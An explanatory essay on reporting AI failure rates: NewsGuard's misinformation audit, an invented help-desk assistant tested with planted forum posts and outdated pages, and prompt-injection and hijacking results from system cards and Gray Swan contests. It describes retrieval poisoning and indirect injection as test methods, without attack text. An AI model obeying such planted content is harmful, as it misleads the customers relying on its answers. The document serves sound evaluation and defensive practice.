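In August 2025 NewsGuard gave ten chatbots three prompts on each of ten false claims and found that 35% of the 300 answers repeated the claim. Desmarais covered the result for Euronews in *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?*, whose headline continues "1 in 3 AI answers are false." The article opens by saying that popular chatbots give readers fake information in one in three answers. It explains only in its last paragraphs that every prompt concerned a known falsehood and that some prompts were malicious.

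NewsGuard made the mistake easier by writing in its press release that AI models "Spread Falsehoods in the News 35% of the Time" and describing the prompts as questions about controversial news topics. Readers could take that to mean ordinary questions about the news. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) was more careful, describing the database of false claims and the three kinds of prompt before giving the percentage.

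Axios did open with the news that the rate had doubled in a year, but part of that increase came from chatbots answering more prompts. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), false answers rose from 18% to 35% while non-responses fell from 31% to zero. Among answered prompts, the false share rose from 26% (18/69) to 35%, an increase of about a third. If non-responses count as failures, the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%.

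The question in the Euronews headline is also hard to answer with 30 prompts per chatbot. Inflection's Pi came last with 57% and Perplexity second to last with 47%, a difference of three answers. Claude, at 10%, did better than Gemini, at 17%, by two answers.

When people quote a percentage without saying how it was measured, they use it for other purposes. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a European language model, cites the March 2025 result as "approximately one-third of responses," without the prompt types, to justify filtering Russian propaganda out of the model's training data. The filter may well be a good idea, but the audit tested finished chatbots, most of them with web search, and does not show that training data caused the false answers. In June 2026 Euronews (2026) wrote that Le Chat had repeated Russian falsehoods 50% of the time in English. That rate pooled all three prompt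 types, and some of the claims came from Iran and China.

A short headline can be accurate. The Decoder's *Mistral's Le Chat spreads Iran war disinformation* continues with "in 60 percent of leading prompts," which names both the subject and the prompt type. For the August 2025 audit, Euronews could have written:

**Chatbots repeated known false claims in 35% of audit answers**

*NewsGuard tested ten chatbots with equal numbers of neutral, leading and malign prompts about ten false news stories. The audit did not measure how often everyday answers are wrong.*

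## Writing both rates into one report

A company that publishes its own test results can make headlines like "1 in 3 AI answers are false" less likely by stating what each rate measures next to the rate itself. In an invented example, a broadband provider's help desk assistant answers customers from manuals, policy pages and a public customer forum. In autumn 2026, the provider's team measured ordinary errors, tested the assistant with outdated and planted documents, and checked live traffic for attacks.

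### The results table

The team graded the answers to 2,000 questions drawn at random from October's logs. It then asked 300 of those questions again, using a copy of the knowledge base after staff had removed known mistakes from it. The assistant answered 285 correctly. For each of the 285, the team prepared an outdated policy page and a planted forum post that both gave the same false answer, and added each to the knowledge base in a separate run. It also searched the passages the model had received for 10,000 of October's queries and found no planted documents.

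| What the team counted | Count | Rate and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in ordinary use | 90 of 2,000 | 4.5% (3.7% to 5.5%) |
| False answer given, nothing added | 0 of 285 | 0% (up to about 1%) |
| False answer given, one outdated document added | 48 of 285 | 16.8% (12.9% to 21.6%) |
| False answer given, one planted document added | 120 of 285 | 42.1% (36.5% to 47.9%) |
| Queries for which a planted document reached the model | 0 of 10,000 | 0% (up to about 0.03%) |
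| Contribution of attacks to October's error rate | Calculated | At most about 0.013 points |

The last row multiplies the highest plausible exposure rate, 0.03%, by the 42.1% of correct answers that a planted document made wrong. If the provider handles 100,000 questions a month, attacks caused at most about 13 false answers in October, compared with about 4,500 wrong answers overall. A real attacker might write better posts than the team did, but even if every exposed query went wrong, attacks would account for only 0.03 percentage points of the error rate, or 30 answers. The 4.5% comes from live traffic and already includes any such answers, so adding the two rates would count them twice.

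The team tested the outdated and planted documents on the same 285 questions, so it can also publish how the errors overlap. Both documents misled the assistant on 40 questions, only the planted one did on 80, and only the outdated one did on eight. The error rate for planted documents is 25.3 percentage points higher than for outdated ones, with an interval from 19.5 to 31.0.

The limit of 0.03% covers only October, and only planted documents that the team's search can recognise. The team can test the search by adding its own planted documents to the sample. If the search finds half of them, the limit doubles to 0.06%. If it finds one in ten, the limit is 0.3%, and attacks could have added about 0.13 points. The search might miss every false forum post that reads like an honest mistake, however large the sample is.

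### Eight fields for every rate

Readers need eight facts to interpret any of these rates. For the help desk, they are:

| Field | Ordinary errors (4.5%) | Outdated document (16.8%) | Planted document (42.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question source | Random sample of October's customer questions | 300 drawn at random from the 2,000 | The same 300 |
| Document condition | Live knowledge base | Clean copy plus one outdated page per question | Clean copy plus one planted post per question |
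| Attacker's budget | None | None | One post, one attempt, no access to the replies |
| Denominator | All 2,000 questions | 285 answered correctly with clean documents | The same 285 |
| Success rule | Mistake that could cost the customer money or service | Reply gives the page's false answer as true | Reply gives the post's false answer as true |
| Judge | Two staff members, with a third for disagreements | The same | The same |
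| Interval | 95% Wilson | 95% Wilson | 95% Wilson |
| Date | 1 to 31 October 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 10 November 2026 |

Comparing the 16.8% for outdated documents with the 42.1% for planted documents is fair, because the two columns differ only in the added document, what its author could do, and the day of the test. The ordinary rate of 4.5% has a different denominator, knowledge base and success rule, so it would be wrong to divide 42.1% by 4.5% and conclude that attacks make the assistant nine times less accurate.

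The denominator may include questions where the outdated page never reached the model. If the page reached it on only 240 of the 285 questions, for example, and all 48 failures were among those, the team should add that the failure rate on those 240 was 20%.

### A summary, a caption and a caveat

Most readers will see a sentence or a chart from the report and never reach the fields. These versions keep the most important ones:

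| | Accurate | Misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | The assistant answered 4.5% of customers' questions wrongly in October; in a separate test, one planted document per question led it to give a false answer to 42% of questions it otherwise got right. | The assistant's error rate is 4.5%, rising to 42% under attack. |
| Figure caption | Left: wrong answers to 2,000 customer questions. Right: false answers to 285 questions that the assistant got right with clean documents, after the team added one outdated or one planted document for each. The panels have different denominators. | The assistant's error rate in normal, outdated and attack conditions. |
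| Caveat | The team found no planted document in the passages for 10,000 of October's queries, so such documents probably reached fewer than 0.03% of that month's queries. The limit excludes documents that the team's search can't recognise, and it doesn't apply to other months. | The team found no attacks, so the risk to customers is negligible. |

The misleading summary presents the two results as one rate that rises, so a reader could conclude that an attack makes 42% of all customers' answers wrong, not just 42% of the answers to targeted questions. The word "rising" also implies that the rate started at 4.5%, but the 285 questions started with no errors because the team had selected only questions the system answered correctly.

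The team added an outdated page for every question and doesn't know what share of real questions has one. Three bars on one axis look like a scale from good conditions to bad, so a reader might take the middle bar to mean that outdated documents cause errors in 16.8% of answers in ordinary use. Two panels with a gap between them make that mistake less likely, though they also make the chart less striking.

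The misleading caveat presents a failed search as proof of safety. It also omits the period covered, so someone could still quote it a year later, after the forum has filled with false posts. A general warning that results may vary in real use would be useless, because it's true of every test and doesn't indicate which way this one might be wrong.

The provider could use the headline "Help desk assistant got 4.5% of customers' questions wrong in October." This leaves out the attack, but it doesn't mislead readers about what the number counts.

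### Two kinds of prompts in the GPT-5.5 card

AI companies face the same problem when they write system cards. In its GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reports results on deliberately difficult prompts and estimates for ordinary traffic under separate headings. Just above the results on difficult prompts, it warns, "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." Anyone who looks up the failure rate for harassment there will see the warning and, soon after, the much lower estimate for ordinary traffic.

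The card also has a useful note about its judge. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% for avoiding hateful content, down from 94.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI traced the lower score to requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow. The table still includes that score, marked with an asterisk, so a reader who copied the number without the note would report a decline in safety that OpenAI had already explained.

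The prompt-injection result in the same card is much harder to interpret. OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 a single score of 0.963 for resisting known attacks hidden in the output of connected services, compared with 0.998 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The failure rate therefore rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. That section doesn't give the number of attacks, the attempts allowed for each or a confidence interval, so the reader can't tell whether GPT-5.5 is weaker or the test was too small to show a difference.

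### One model, four injection rates

Later results illustrate how much those missing fields matter. OpenAI's publications and a news report contain four prompt-injection failure rates for one model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | Failure rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks through connected services | 0.0% | Number of attempts not given |
| Direct attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker | 0.05% | Share of attacks |
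| Indirect attacks by the automated attacker | 3.8% | Average per query |
| Attacks collected by the company Gray Swan | 27.0% | At least one success in 15 attempts per scenario |

The first rate comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August version of the model, and the second from TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The others are comparison figures in the GPT-6 Astra card. The 3.8% assumes that the card's earlier score of 96.23% belongs to GPT-5.6 Sol, its usual baseline. The versions may differ slightly, but the choice of attacks and attempts probably explains most of the spread. Because the published rates range from 0% to 27%, a salesperson or competitor could quote whichever one suits them.

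None of the four is an exposure rate, and the prompt-injection sections of the August and Astra cards don't provide one, so a reader can't use them to estimate how many people's assistants will obey an attacker's instructions. OpenAI already estimates the prevalence of disallowed content from its own traffic. It could try to estimate exposure to attacks in a similar way, though this estimate would also miss whatever OpenAI fails to detect.

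The Gray Swan result is the best documented of the four. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one of Gray Swan's public competitions in hijacking AI agents. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 1,810 attacks selected from two such contests in 2026. It reports an attack success rate of 8.5% across 15 attempts per scenario, and its chart also shows the rates for one and ten attempts. The card names the kinds of task and states that OpenAI's safeguards were on.

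Even a well-documented result can lose some of its fields when it is quoted. ctsd's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by a German IT company, opens by saying that the model repels direct prompt injections 99.99% of the time but fails in 8.5% of cases when the attack comes through documents. The 8.5% is the rate over 15 attempts, but many readers will take it to mean that one poisoned document in 12 succeeds. Without the other points on OpenAI's chart, the rate for one attempt could be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%. The low figure applies if all scenarios are equally vulnerable, and the high one if attacks always work on some scenarios and never on the rest.

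The comparison with direct attacks is also unfair. The article compares a 0.01% failure rate on OpenAI's own direct attacks with an 8.5% failure rate over repeated attempts with Gray Swan's indirect attacks. OpenAI's own test of indirect attacks gave an average failure rate of 0.21% per query, which is a fairer comparison with the 0.01%. By that measure, indirect attacks succeed about 20 times as often as direct ones, rather than 850 times. A better opening would be: "In 8.5% of test scenarios, at least one of 15 attempts to hijack GPT-6 Astra succeeded."

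The report should also name the exact model behind each percentage. OpenAI's results for the GPT-6 family include the score 99.79% twice, once for GPT-6 Astra's resistance to indirect attacks and once for GPT-6 Luna's resistance to direct ones, according to 鲍's October 2026 article on a Chinese financial news site, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, resisted indirect attacks only 95.80% of the time, a failure rate 20 times Astra's. A reader who saw only that "GPT-6" scored 99.79% could easily apply the score to the wrong model and the wrong type of attack.

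Anthropic's February 2026 system card gave attack success rates by type of product, number of attempts and whether safeguards were on, according to VentureBeat, a technology news site. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. Buyers can choose the rate that fits their product and the number of attempts they expect, which a single score doesn't allow. Anthropic's November card for Claude Fable 5.2 again has a separate section on prompt injection in agents, according to Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

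### Factual errors in the newer cards

OpenAI's August 2026 card reports factual errors well. It describes three sets of prompts: conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations in which users had flagged mistakes, and difficult questions on medicine, law and finance. For each set, it gives the share of claims with an error and the share of answers with at least one, as judged by a model with web access. OpenAI warns that these rates don't reflect how common errors are in ordinary use. OpenAI also ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, because most people use the model that way.

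Judged against the eight fields, the card mainly lacks an error rate for ordinary questions. The August 2025 card for GPT-5 included one. The hallucination sections for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra cover only conversations in which users had flagged errors. OpenAI presumably uses these difficult sets because they are more sensitive to improvements, but customers can't tell from them how often an everyday answer is wrong.

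Relative improvements can also confuse readers. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI states that the model's claims are "23% more likely to be factually correct" than its predecessor's. Taken literally, this is possible only if at most 81% of the older model's claims were correct, since 81% times 1.23 is about 100%. OpenAI may have meant 23% fewer false claims. Giving both models' absolute rates would have made the meaning clear.

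A change on a difficult test set may also not appear in ordinary use. The August card reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the previous model in simulated conversations about self-harm, where 90.1% of its replies met OpenAI's rules, compared with 96.7% for the previous model. When OpenAI tried the model with real users, it saw no increase in undesirable replies. The simulated conversations may contain dangers too rare to show up in a trial, or they may be a poor guide to how this model behaves in use. Publishing both results lets readers see that the reason for the difference is unresolved.

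### What official guidance covers

There is only a partial standard format for such a report. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance on automated tests of language models. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency acknowledges that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations are only beginning to emerge. The draft could apply to a planted-document test if software runs and scores it, but not to testing in which people revise attacks by hand.

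NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, is more explicit about scope. Its July document on good evaluation practice excludes adversarial testing and the interpretation of results. That is reasonable for a technical guide, but those are the two subjects the help desk's team most needs to explain.

A companion NIST publication, AI 800-3, is more helpful on the interval field. It covers generalized accuracy, NIST's term for accuracy on the wider population of questions that a test is supposed to represent. NIST estimates this with a statistical model that also measures how difficult each question is. When NIST tried the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks, the intervals were often more precise than those from current techniques.

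The help desk probably doesn't need such a model for one assistant and 285 questions, but its report should state which population the interval describes. The range from 36.5% to 47.9% is for questions like those customers asked in October. If the team cared only about these 285 questions, the uncertainty would come only from differences between repeated runs and from mistakes by the judge, and the interval could be much narrower. Neither interval would cover the error rate for an attacker who chose the most vulnerable questions.

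### Judging security by the worst case alone

A security specialist might object to publishing the 42.1% at all. Attackers choose their questions deliberately and keep posting until something works, and one success may be enough. On this view, the team should report only whether any attack within the threat model succeeds. OpenAI's worst-case jailbreak test of GPT-6 Astra takes a similar approach.

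The objection is right when a single successful attack would be disastrous. If an agent can empty a bank account, its owner should care far more about whether anyone can make it do so than about the average attempt. An attack on the broadband help desk might give a customer the wrong notice period for cancelling a contract. That harm matters too, but the total depends heavily on how many customers it reaches.

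A worst-case verdict also often fails to distinguish between systems, because nearly every system fails if attackers try hard enough. All 13 models failed in the hijacking competition that CAISI described, and a buyer who saw only that result would have no reason to prefer the more resistant ones.

Judge errors also make worst-case results less reliable. In its August card, OpenAI expects results to vary more when the attacker has many attempts, because both the model and the judge must be right every time. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of safe replies as unsafe, at random, a perfectly safe model has a 63% chance of appearing to fail at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A person should therefore read the replies that decide a worst-case result.

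The strongest reason to keep the ordinary rate is that a system can pass every attack test by being useless. If the help desk assistant refused all questions, no planted post could make it give a false answer, but customers would have to telephone instead. The team could address most of the specialist's concern by reporting the ordinary error rate alongside the attack success rate after one, five and 25 attempts, as far as its threat model allows.

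### Readers who want one number

Managers comparing products often ask for one number, and a journalist may have room for only one. If the team doesn't choose that number, someone else will pick one from the table, perhaps the largest. Being able to control which number people repeat is a better reason to give a single figure than simplicity alone.

A weighted average is the wrong way to combine the two rates. Weighting by exposure gives the help desk a rate of 4.5%, the same as its ordinary rate. The average would still round to 4.5% if planted documents fooled the assistant every time, because they reached so few queries. A buyer couldn't use it to tell this assistant from one that resisted every attack. Equal weighting gives 23.3%, which is not the error rate for October's customers or for the questions under attack.

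The author can instead choose the number that suits the decision and include its description. A notice to customers should give the 4.5%, since customers want to know whether to trust an answer. A manager deciding whether the assistant should search the public forum needs the 42.1%, along with the limit on exposure and its date. The description can be short enough to fit on a slide, as in "42% of tested questions, with one planted document each".

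Buyers who need a single verdict can set a separate limit for each rate. A company might accept at most 5% wrong answers in ordinary use and at most 20% false answers with one planted document per question. The help desk assistant would stay within the first limit but exceed the second, so the company could reject it or ask the provider to remove the forum from its search.
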